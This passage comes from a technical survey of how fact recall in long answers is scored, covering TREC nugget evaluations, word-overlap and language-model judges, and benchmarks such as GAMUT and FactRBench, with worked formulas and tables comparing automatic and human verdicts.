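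The unit of scoring also matters. LongRecall penalizes every false match, while the label match rate can leave some uncounted. If an answer covers three of ten facts and a judge credits six, half of the judge's matches are wrong, but a score of 0.6 still fits the label for a partial answer. This could have made the end-to-end metric look better than it was in the automatic test. It can't explain why that metric still came first in the human check, which was done on individual statements.

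The available data thus rule out the judge model as the sole cause of either ranking, and the scoring unit as the sole cause of the end-to-end metric's success on *WikiContradict*. They can't separate the effects of list length and input format. An experiment could do so by giving one current judge the same reference facts in both short and long lists, presenting the answer both as prose and as extracted facts, and comparing every verdict with human labels.

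## Comparisons with human assessors in the TREC evaluations

A shared evaluation tests whether a matcher ranks many competing systems as people would, whereas labelled pairs and planted omissions test its results on particular facts or answers. Most of the evidence on such rankings comes from TREC, an evaluation that the US standards institute NIST runs every year. Each TREC "track" has a task, for which research groups submit "runs", each containing one system's answers to all of the track's questions, or "topics". NIST's assessors then judge a selection of the runs.

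### Nuggets and the 2003 procedure

In 2003, TREC introduced definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which take several facts to answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot of the scoring method with 25 questions and eight runs. An assessor read all the responses to a question, listed the facts, or nuggets, that an answer should contain, and marked the vital ones. The assessor then noted which nuggets each response contained, whatever the wording.

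For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. One response contained two of the vital nuggets and one of the others, so its vital recall was 2/3.

Precision was harder to measure, because the assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. TREC used length instead. A response could have 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained. If it contained k nuggets and was l characters long, then

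P = min(1, 100k/l)

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

where R is vital recall and β sets how much recall matters. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 in 2004. With β = 5, length had little effect. If the Reeve response had been 1,000 characters long, P would have been 0.3, but F would still have been 0.64, close to its recall of 0.67. The early results are therefore relevant to fact recall, even though the official score also included length.

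### Rank correlation and disagreement between assessors

Kendall's tau, introduced earlier, compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time. If there are n systems and no ties, and D pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, then

τ = 1 − 2D / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the pilot, two assessors judged every question, each with their own list of nuggets. The two sets of average scores ordered all but one of the 28 pairs of runs the same way, so Kendall's τ = 1 − 2/28 = 0.93. But the assessors who had not written the question scored all eight runs higher, by between 0.035 and 0.109.

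The same assessors had earlier given each response overall marks for content and organization. Four pairs of runs changed order under those marks, for a tau of 0.71. Eight runs are too few for a firm comparison, but the nugget lists may have made the assessors more consistent. Voorhees attributes much of the earlier variation to assessors interpreting "organization" differently.

Assessors can also disagree about which nuggets are vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, identify this as a major source of differences in opinion. A matcher that finds the same nuggets as a person could therefore still produce a different vital recall if it used another assessor's list of vital nuggets.

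### POURPRE: ranking systems by word overlap

Lin and Demner-Fushman wanted to score new systems without waiting for assessors. Their program, POURPRE, still needed a human-written nugget list but replaced the assessor's matching with a count of shared words:

match score = (words of the nugget found in the answer string) / (all words of the nugget)

Answers at that time were lists of text fragments, usually copied from news articles. The program compared each nugget with one fragment at a time and kept the highest match score. Vital recall was the average of these scores over the vital nuggets.

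One response to the question "What is the Cassini space probe?" included a fragment about the probe's 32 kilograms of plutonium fuel for a seven-year journey to Venus and Saturn. The table below applies the formula to that fragment, counting each distinct word once and requiring exact matches.

| Vital nugget | Assessor's verdict | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| seven year journey | Present | 3/3 |
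| 32 kilograms plutonium powered | Present | 2/4 |
| explore remote planet and its rings and moons, Saturn | Absent | 3/8 |
| Cassini, NASA's biggest and most complex interplanetary probe | Absent | 3/8 |
| carries 12 packages scientific instruments and a probe | Absent | 3/8 |
| send Huygens to probe atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon | Absent | 3/10 |
| four year study mission | Absent | 1/4 |
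| Titan 4-B Rocket | Absent | 0/3 |

The assessor found two of the eight vital nuggets, a recall of 0.25. POURPRE's scores add up to about 3.2, a recall of 0.40. Much of the excess comes from matching words such as "and" and "probe". The fuel nugget is present but scores only slightly higher than three absent ones, because the fragment has "kilogram" and "power" instead of "kilograms" and "powered".

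Despite such errors, the program ranked systems well. Lin and Demner-Fushman compared its rankings with the official ones. They did the same for ROUGE, with all the nuggets joined together as its reference text.

| Official ranking | POURPRE, τ | ROUGE, τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, β = 5 | 0.878 | 0.807 to 0.843 |
| 2003, β = 3 | 0.886 | 0.780 to 0.816 |
| 2004, β = 3 | 0.833 | 0.780 to 0.786 |

They describe a tau above 0.8 as good and 0.9 as the level researchers generally aim for. Giving rare words more weight did not help. Reducing words to their stems would fix the fuel nugget, but it changed tau by less than 0.02 in either direction.

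For 2003 with β = 5, POURPRE ranked 81 of the 1,431 pairs of runs in the opposite order from the official scores. The official scores differed by less than 0.02 in 48 of these pairs, and no reversed pair differed by more than 0.061. NIST estimated that a difference of about 0.1 was needed to conclude with 95% confidence that one run was better, so all the reversed pairs were too close for the official scores to rank reliably.

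These results probably don't apply to language models' answers. The 2003 systems mostly copied text, and the assessors wrote their nuggets after reading the responses, so the nuggets and responses often used the same words. A language model is more likely to paraphrase, which would lower its match scores.

### The 2024 track: people or a model at each step

In 2024, AutoNuggetizer scored search-and-write systems in a new TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Participants received 301 queries from Bing search logs, such as "how using maps can impact your pedagogy". The assessors judged 45 runs on 56 of these queries. *The Great Nugget Recall* compares people with GPT-4o at writing the nuggets and at assigning them, TREC's term for deciding which nuggets an answer contains.

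The nuggets came from three sources:

- **People.** For 20 topics, assessors wrote up to 20 nuggets each from documents that people had judged relevant. This took about 2.5 hours per topic.
- **A model, then people.** For the other 36 topics, GPT-4o drafted 30 nuggets from such documents, and assessors added, deleted and merged them. This took about an hour per topic.
- **A model alone.** For all 301 topics, GPT-4o wrote the nuggets from documents that a language model had judged relevant, and the program kept at most 20.

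For each of the 56 topics, the assessor who had prepared the list read every answer and assigned the nuggets without seeing the model's labels. AutoAssign used GPT-4o for the same task.

*The Great Nugget Recall* first compares the fully automatic procedure with human assignment of edited nuggets. For strict vital recall, tau across runs was 0.887, or about 56 reversed pairs of runs out of 990. Within single topics, the average tau was 0.490, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order, ignoring ties.

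Next, the researchers kept the edited nuggets and automated only the assignment. The average within topics rose to 0.662, which means about one pair in six was reversed. Some of the disagreement in the fully automatic procedure therefore came from the list of nuggets rather than the assignment.

Agreement was lower when people had written the nuggets themselves: the fully automatic procedure had a tau across runs of 0.727. The smaller number of topics explains part of the drop, because edited nuggets also gave a lower tau, 0.826, on a subset of 20 topics. The researchers suggest that the model's drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them. If so, the 0.887 is partly due to the edited lists resembling the automatic ones.

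### How the 2024 judge differed from the assessors

People and GPT-4o assigned the same nuggets to the same answers, so their labels are directly comparable.

| Nuggets | Who assigned them | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | People | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by people | People | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
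| Written by people | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o chose full support and no support less often than the human assessors did, and partial support much more often. Strict scoring gives no credit for partial support. On the edited nuggets, GPT-4o's strict score over all labels is 8.4 points below the human one. With half credit for partial support, GPT-4o's score would be 36.6% and the human score 38.9%, a gap of 2.3 points.

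Half credit would hide the difference, but the individual labels would still disagree. People and GPT-4o agreed that 23.8% of the edited nuggets were fully supported. If the human labels are right, GPT-4o missed about a third of the covered nuggets (ν = 0.33) and credited about 5% of the uncovered ones (φ = 0.05). It disagreed with people on about 15% of strict verdicts, or roughly two of the 14 nuggets on an average list. The resulting kappa is about 0.65, compared with 0.83 among the human annotators of QAMPARI facts in the LongRecall study.

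The earlier example about African rulers and the triangular trade shows how one label can change a score. GPT-4o labelled the vital nugget that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms as only partially supported. The full answer, printed in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), mentions guns among the goods the rulers received, and later that they exchanged captives for goods that were often "luxury items or weapons". This seems to entail the nugget. If GPT-4o had labelled it as fully supported, strict vital recall on the five sample nuggets would have risen from 2/4 to 3/4.

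Human labels can also be wrong. Only one person assigned the nuggets for each topic in 2024, so disagreement between assessors can't be measured from the data. *The Great Nugget Recall* acknowledges this limitation and warns that another model or prompt might give different results.

### Why averages agree when single verdicts do not

A topic with edited nuggets has about nine vital ones, so one changed verdict moves an answer's score by about 0.11. That can easily reverse the ranking of two answers with similar scores. Over many topics, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

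Suppose run A truly beats run B by 0.05 on every topic, and matching errors shift the measured difference by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.15. On one topic, A scores higher about 63% of the time. Averaging over 36 topics divides the standard deviation by six, to 0.025, and A then scores higher about 98% of the time. If every pair of runs were like this, the expected tau would be about 0.26 within topics and 0.95 across runs, even though the judge would be equally accurate in both cases.

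The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and favour neither run. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one system, and these errors can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of paraphrased answers. A high tau across runs shows that such errors had little effect on the ranking of the systems tested, but a new system with an unusual style might still be misjudged.

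*The Great Nugget Recall* similarly recommends the automatic scores for comparing systems but calls the method inadequate for "fine-grained debugging of individual answers". A developer who wants to know which facts an answer left out needs reliable verdicts on individual facts, and a high tau across runs does not guarantee them.

### The 2025 track: longer queries and a more generous judge

The 2025 track replaced short queries with "narratives" of several sentences. The query about the social impact of sport, for example, also asked how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes. Four language models drafted the nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged the drafts, and assessors edited the result. GPT-4.1 was also the judge.

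Human assessors assigned the edited nuggets for 20 runs on 22 narratives. Tau between human and automatic assignment is about 0.84, calculated from the rounded scores that Upadhyay and colleagues published. For the fully automatic procedure, it is about 0.82. As in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues found more variation on single narratives than in averages across narratives.

The overall tau of 0.84 is high partly because some runs were easy to tell apart. People's scores for the 20 runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, and almost any matcher could separate the best run from the worst. Among the eight runs that people scored highest, tau was only about 0.67. Rankings of the leading systems are therefore likely to be less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

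The judge was also no longer stricter than people. GPT-4.1 gave every one of the 20 runs a higher score than the assessors did, and its average was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for people. The increase varied from 0.03 to 0.16:

| Run | Human assignment | GPT-4.1 assignment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | +0.10 |
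| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.16 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.25 | +0.03 |

Subtracting the average difference from every score would not restore the human ranking, because LAS-agentic-RAG-selector would still be ahead of uema2lab_B4, which the human assessors ranked higher.

The model, the queries and the way of drafting nuggets all changed between the two years, so the reversal could have several causes. But it shows that language-model judges are not always as strict as they were in 2024. Adjusting the 2025 scores upward to allow for a strict judge would have made them less accurate.

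Upadhyay and colleagues also report how many parts of each narrative an answer covers. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of the part's nuggets, so a single false positive can make a whole part count as covered. For LAS-agentic-RAG-agent, coverage of the parts was 0.65 with human assignment and 0.80 with GPT-4.1.

### The 2026 track: one judge and different lists

For 2026, TREC raised the answer limit to 1,024 words. Two participating teams have published official results. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report three sets of coverage scores, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged which items each answer covered in all three. One set used criteria that people had written for 17 narratives. The other two covered 25 further narratives, one with nuggets from people and the other with nuggets from software. Because the model made all the judgments,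 the results show how the choice of list affects recall, but not how often the model agrees with people.

Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, report a vital recall of 0.461 for their system on the human-written nuggets and 0.077 on the automatic ones. They describe this as a difference between human assessment and automatic assignment. If Zendel and colleagues are right that a model made every assignment, the drop must come from the lists. Other systems also scored much lower on the automatic nuggets:

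| System | Human criteria, 17 narratives | Human nuggets, 25 narratives | Automatic nuggets, same 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| facets | 0.831 | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| DMLabRAGMerge (Irankhah and colleagues) | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| Track median | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |

These four systems keep the same order on both sets of nuggets, but the gaps between them change a lot. The lead of sol-research-first over facets is 0.057 with human nuggets and 0.259 with automatic ones. A rank correlation would not show this change because it depends only on their order. The human-nugget scores are also slightly lower because two of the 25 narratives had no vital nuggets and counted as zero, which made 0.920 the highest possible score.

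The assessors also chose the answer they preferred from pairs of answers. They preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first on 13 of the first 17 narratives, although owa-glm5 had lower recall. On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered 25% of the vital items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first covered 75% and won six of 14.

A reader may value clarity more than an extra fact, so these preferences don't show that the coverage verdicts were wrong. The answers from owa-glm5 were shorter and easier to read on average, though Zendel and colleagues could not establish that this caused the preference. The assessors favoured sol-research-first on the other 25 narratives, where they first wrote their own nuggets, but the difference could have been due to chance.

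Recall also rose with answer length. Within topics, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.42 for the human criteria and 0.72 for the automatic nuggets. As explained earlier, this correlation doesn't establish that the judge made more false matches in longer answers.

### A few-shot judge for reports on news articles

In DRAGUN, another 2025 track, systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, three assessors used the open web to research the publisher, the author and the main claims. One of them then merged their lists into at most ten questions, each with one or more short expected answers. For an article from The Verge, one question was what The Verge is, and an expected answer was that it is a technology news site owned by Vox Media.

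In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) built a judge for these lists with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. For each article, the judge's prompt contained the expected answers and two reports that an assessor had already labelled, which served as worked examples ("few-shot" prompting). The judge labelled each expected answer in a new report as supported, partly supported, contradicted or absent. Partial support earned half credit, and important questions counted up to four times as much as minor ones.

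Across 26 runs, tau between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.872. The judge and the assessors gave the same label in 86.7% of cases. As with ALCE's claim recall, this agreement is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the assessors had labelled 86.4% of the expected answers as absent, and a judge that always chose that label would have agreed with them about as often.

Kappa was 0.50, well below the raw agreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. They also report an AC1 of 0.85, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. For fact recall, separate error rates for covered and missing facts would be more useful than either figure.

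The worked examples may have helped by showing the judge how a particular assessor applied the labels to a particular article. The study did not test the same judge without examples, so their effect is unknown. To use the judge in the same way on a new article, a person must first label two reports for that article.

### Objections to replacing assessors

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a language model writes the nuggets, a capable competing system can reproduce or approximate them, which distorts the comparison. The system would gain points for producing the same facts as the evaluator's model, whether or not readers need those facts. Human editing only partly solves this problem, because many edited nuggets still originate with the model. To test the problem, the paper uses a 2024 TREC pilot on report writing, for which people wrote the nuggets without a language model.

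The 2026 scores give this objection only limited support. Four of the runs from Zendel and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol throughout and kept most of their score on the automatic nuggets, while their other three lost much more. But Irankhah and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-Sol to extract claims, and their system's score almost collapsed on the automatic list, so having a model in common was not enough to predict the nuggets.

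If the evaluator builds the nugget list from documents or responses that the competing systems returned, the list may also omit facts that every system missed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having assessors research each article on the open web before they saw any reports. However, some expected answers may then be absent from the document collection that the systems have to search.

Another objection is that rank correlation is too easy a test. TREC Auto-Judge, a pilot that invites researchers to submit automatic judges, evaluates them mainly by Kendall's tau between their rankings of systems and the official rankings from four TREC tracks. A judge can do well on that measure while making many wrong decisions about individual facts. The organisers also plan to report other measures. For fact recall, the most informative additions would be ν and φ for each system, which would show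 whether the judge favours some systems over others.

The main argument for automation is that it saves labour. At 2.5 hours per topic, writing nuggets by hand for all 301 queries in the 2024 track would have taken about 750 hours, not including the time needed to assess answers. Even with the work limited to 56 topics, NIST could judge only the two highest-priority runs from each group. *The Great Nugget Recall* proposes a compromise in which people prepare the nuggets and a model assigns them. Preparing a topic's list takes the same amount of work however many systems are evaluated, while the work of assignment grows with each new system, so this division saves the most labour when many systems answer the same questions.

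## Benchmarks of current models: the form of the fact list and the choice of judge

The TREC tracks had human assessors whose verdicts could serve as a standard. Three recent benchmarks of long answers report no human verdicts on coverage, so their scores depend on how the fact list was built and on a judge whose error rates are unknown.

The newest benchmark is GAMUT, which Meta released in August 2026. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,813 questions, each about a photograph. A person wearing smart glasses might ask such questions about an object in view, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how to cook it.

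### Why a flat list can misjudge an answer

A flat list treats every reference fact as a separate requirement. Suppose a user photographs a cassava root and asks which traditional dishes use it, and the list names seven. Any two would satisfy the user, but an answer that names two has a fact recall of 2/7, or 0.29. Cutting the list to two dishes would be worse, because an answer that names two of the other five would then score zero.

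A flat list gives too much credit when the order of steps matters. Suppose the answer should also explain that the cook peels the root, soaks it and then boils it. An answer that puts soaking before peeling still contains all three steps, so it gets full credit unless the list includes the order as a separate fact.

### Five item types and their checks

A GAMUT list starts as a structured outline, which Chen and colleagues call a meta-rubric. Each item has one of five types and one of three importance levels (answer-critical, valuable or context). The importance levels resemble TREC's division of nuggets into vital and okay. Fixed rules then turn the outline into a flat list of checks for the judge.

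| Item type | Contents | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact | One |
| Strict list | A set in which every member matters | One per member |
| Flexible list | A pool from which an answer should name enough members | One or two minimum numbers, plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | Steps in a meaningful order | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A connection or contrast between things | One for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

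For an answer-critical list of seven dishes, the rules produce one answer-critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which names all seven, and a separate check for each dish, one level below answer-critical. Lists of more than seven members get higher minimums instead of individual checks, because dozens of minor checks would overwhelm the other checks. A list or process can also have a check for an overall pattern, for instance that a dish made with various meats always uses red meat.

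Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the result. The list therefore still has to be complete, because an answer that names two genuine dishes missing from it doesn't meet the minimum. The order check also has a gap. It penalizes reversed steps but not missing ones, so read literally, it passes an answer that mentions a single step.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a flat list would be wrong for 98% of their questions, because that share has at least one item that isn't simple knowledge. This figure is probably too high, since a strict list produces the same checks as a series of single facts, and a relationship also breaks down into ordinary facts. Flexible lists do need a new kind of check, and they appear in 86% of the questions. Processes appear in 17%.

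### The score and its penalty for contradictions

The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these verdicts at one level of importance, then

level score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

The total is 0.6 times the answer-critical score plus 0.3 times the valuable score plus 0.1 times the context score. Like each level score, it lies between −1 and 1.

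Suppose an answer identifies the cassava, names two of the seven dishes, includes all three steps but swaps the first two, and gives the plant's origin as "the Americas", while the fact list has South America.

| Level | Checks | Verdicts | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-critical | Name, two dishes, three steps, order of steps | Five met, one contradicted | (5 − 2)/(5 + 2) = 0.43 |
| Valuable | Seven individual dishes | Two met, five missing | 2/7 = 0.29 |
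| Context | Origin of the plant | One partly met | 0.5/1 = 0.50 |

The total is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.39. With the steps in the right order, the score would be 0.74. If the answer left out the soaking, the score would be 0.64, because one check would be missing and none contradicted. The judge's prompt has no example of a wrong order, so a judge could also label the reversal "partly met", and changing that one label would raise the score from 0.39 to 0.69.

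The flexible list reduces the penalty for naming only two dishes, but an otherwise perfect answer would still lose credit for the other five and score 0.79.

The penalty also makes the score differ from fact recall. GPT-4o met fewer of the checks than Qwen3-VL 235B (29.7% against 39.4%) but scored higher (34.2% against 33.0%), mainly because it contradicted only 3.4% of the checks, while Qwen contradicted 8.7%. Whether a contradiction deserves so much more weight than an omission depends on the subject. In the medical cases discussed at the start, omissions caused most of the severe errors.

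Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 58.7%. It met 55.2% of the checks, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%.

### Three judges on the same answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge. To test whether the ranking depended on the choice of judge, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B score the same 14 models on all 1,813 questions. The table shows eight of the models.

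| Model | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Qwen as judge | Qwen minus Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 58.7 | 67.0 | +8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 60.1 | +7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 51.7 | 60.9 | +9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 33.6 | 38.8 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 31.2 | 44.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3 | 16.7 | 22.1 | +3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1 | 12.8 | 18.6 | +4.5 |
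| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 12.6 | 23.0 | +9.3 |

Gemini and Claude ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for any one model differed by at most 1.8 points. Qwen scored every model 3.8 to 11.0 points higher than Gemini did. It ordered 4 of the 91 pairs of models differently from the other two judges, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.91.

Chen and colleagues state that no judge favours its own answers. That holds for Gemini and Claude, but Qwen3-VL 235B raised its own score more than any other model's, and three of the four reversals moved a Qwen model up. The other 12 models gained 6.5 points on average. Some of Qwen's extra gain may have another cause, since Qwen as a judge was generally more generous to answers that addressed more of the checks. GPT-5.4 left about as many checks unaddressed as Qwen3-VL 235B and gained 8.4 points. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 8B also left similar numbers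 of checks unaddressed, and GPT-4o gained 4.6 points while Qwen3-VL 8B gained 9.3.

### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

The ranking doesn't depend on whether Gemini or Claude is the judge, but their verdicts could share errors because both received the same checks and prompt. The prompt tells the judge to evaluate "holistically, not mechanistically" and to consider whether a reader would find the answer useful. This could lead any judge to credit a helpful passage that lacks the required fact. The prompt also presents all the checks for a question at once, so a verdict on one could influence the others.

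Similar averages also do not show that the judges agreed on individual facts. Each model's score combines about 27,600 verdicts. Two judges who each wrongly credited a different 5% of the checks where the fact was missing would produce nearly the same total. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed on individual checks.

At least two annotators approved each question, and a small trained team revised the checks in two rounds, opening the cited web pages to see whether they supported each fact. But Chen and colleagues do not report comparing the judges' verdicts with human ones, so ν and φ are unknown for all three judges.

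Changing the judge also doesn't change the fact lists, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted. Gemini models took three of the top four places. They may be the best models, but they may also tend to mention the facts that a related model included. Claude judged the answers against the same lists, so its verdicts can't show whether this happened. Comparing the models on lists that people wrote without a model's draft could show it.

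A model that fails to recognize the object in a photograph can miss many facts about it. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question and dropped the check on its identity, scores rose by 6.8 to 22.3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the least and fell from third place to fifth. Low recall on the original questions therefore reflects poor recognition as well as incomplete answers.

### FactRBench and lists made from other answers

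Liu and colleagues exclude open-ended questions from FactRBench, the benchmark they published with *VeriFact*. GPT-4o flagged questions with many acceptable answers, such as one about the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, and people inspected the result. This left 649 questions that users had asked chatbots. Liu and colleagues added 447 from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics.

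For the chatbot questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote an answer, and the fact list contains every fact extracted from these answers that a web search supported. For the Reddit questions, the facts come from highly rated human answers, at least two per question.

The VeriFact program extracted the facts. It starts with the facts that SAFE extracts, and three language models then look for facts that lack a condition or comparison and for causal or temporal links that SAFE left out. If any of the three flags a problem, VeriFact revises the facts. Liu and colleagues tested the program on answers that SAFE had handled particularly badly. VeriFact left 22.5% of its facts incomplete and covered 87.1% of the facts that people had written, compared with 56.7% and 77.5% for SAFE. GPT-4o produced these figures and was also one of the three models that flagged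 problems, which could have favoured VeriFact. But a version without GPT-4o did almost as well, with 26.3% of facts incomplete and 86.4% coverage.

More complete facts make the list more accurate but also harder to match, because an answer must then include each condition.

The origin of the list seems to have had a large effect on recall:

| Model | Wrote part of the chatbot lists? | Recall, chatbot questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
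|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 24B | No | 61.5% | 17.5% |

The four models that supplied the chatbot lists took the top four places on those questions. On the Reddit questions, they came first, fifth, seventh and ninth of twelve. Liu and colleagues warn that the chatbot lists may inflate the four models' scores. If each model supplied a quarter of the list and covered all of its own facts, GPT-4o covered about 70% of the other models' facts and Llama 3.1 405B about 58%. Mistral 123B, which supplied none of the facts, covered 67% of the whole list. The two sets of questions also differ, so the lists may not explain the whole change in ranking.

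Liu and colleagues attribute the low Reddit scores to the greater diversity of human answers. The way the list combines several answers also affects the scores. Each question has 2.83 human answers on average, so if those answers shared no facts, a copy of one of them would score only about 35%.

The lists may also repeat the same claim many times. A chatbot list has roughly 285 facts, about 71 from each model's answer, and Liu and colleagues describe no step for merging duplicates. Their example about the official language of the United States, which had a recall of 33.72%, suggests that repetition is common. That percentage requires a list of at least 86 facts, with at least 29 covered by the answer. If the single sentence they print is the whole answer, the judge found at least 29 reference facts in it, so either the list repeats a few claims in many forms or the judge credited facts that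 the sentence doesn't contain.

That judge was Llama 3.3 70B. It received the answer and one reference fact, without the question, and replied yes or no. *VeriFact* reports kappa values for the detection of faulty extractions, but no human check of the coverage verdicts. On the Reddit questions, a small difference in φ could change the ranking. The top seven models are within 1.6 points of each other, and their answers miss more than 80% of the facts. A model whose answers raised φ by 0.02 would gain about 1.7 points.

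### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues build their lists from documents instead of answers. Their program retrieves pages about the question, a language model extracts facts from them, and a clustering step merges near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

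w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. As in the formula from Huang and colleagues, weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all facts, but here there is no half credit.

With α = β = 1, invented ratings for the Corrow Bridge facts give these weights:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | Covered? |
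|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designer | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | Yes |
| 2. Opening in 1931 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| 3. Longest bridge in the county | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No |
| 4. Flood of 1954 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 5. Ban on lorries and its reason | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No |

Weighted recall is 5.25/7.00 = 0.75, compared with 0.60 when every fact counts equally. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has no effect on the score. Weighting also changes how much each matching error affects the score. Missing the opening date would lower this score by 0.29, while wrongly crediting the lorry ban would raise it by 0.11.

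Jafari and colleagues found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. This finding depends on the ratings, which they did not compare with human ratings.

The coverage prompt is stricter than GAMUT's and close to the definition of coverage used here. A fact counts only if a careful reader who had only the answer's claims would be confident that the fact is true. The judge may combine several claims and must list the ones it used, which would make its verdicts easy for a person to check. But Jafari and colleagues report no such check and don't name the judge model.

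### Why the biography scores are so low

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. LongForm consists of instructions that a language model wrote from existing documents. The main results, which give every fact equal weight, vary widely between the sets:

| Questions | Reference facts per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3% to 14.1% | 3.0% to 10.9% |
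| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6% to 38.6% | 30.3% to 44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1% to 33.4% | 4.4% to 8.5% |

The best model covered only about one of the 11 facts in a typical biography. Jafari and colleagues do not explain why, but their methods suggest several possible causes.

Under the extraction prompt, each reference fact should be "something unusual about the topic" rather than a general statement. A list of unusual details would be hard to cover in an ordinary biography. The strict coverage prompt could also lower recall by leading the judge to reject matches that another judge would accept. But the same methods gave recalls of up to 44.4% on LongFact, so neither prompt can fully explain the low recall.

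Precision is a better clue because it doesn't depend on the reference list. Recall was about as low on LongForm as on the biographies, but precision was much higher on LongForm. GPT-4o mini made about 28 claims per biography, and the retrieved evidence supported fewer than four of them. Poor retrieval could explain both the low recall and the low precision on the biographies. If the program found a page about another person with the same name, a correct biography would fail on both measures. If it found the right page but retrieved only a few passages from it, many true claims would lack support.

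The models may also have known little about these people. Llama 3.1 70B had about twice the recall of the 8B version (9.9% and 5.0%), as one would expect if missing knowledge limited recall. Claims that contradicted the evidence were also most common in biographies, though a page about the wrong person could produce those.

The measured recall of 3.0% nearly rules out a permissive judge as a major source of error. Measured recall is at least (1 − r)φ, where r is the true recall and φ is the share of uncovered facts that the judge marks as covered. Even if the answers covered half the facts, φ could be at most 0.06. Any large error must therefore come from missed matches, bad evidence or a poor list. Comparing 50 biographies by hand with their retrieved pages and fact lists would probably show which.

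### Scoring the same outputs by word overlap and by a judge

When a benchmark changes both its questions and its judge, nobody can tell which change altered the ranking. Scoring the same outputs with two matchers avoids this problem. Two studies from 2026 did this and found that word overlap and a judge disagreed, but neither study measured fact recall.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured the precision of captions that 14 small models wrote for 4,870 images, comparing each caption with three human ones. The lexical measure was the share of the caption's content words that also appeared in the human captions. For the second measure, a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the caption into claims and calculated the share that the human captions supported, leaving out claims those captions didn't address.

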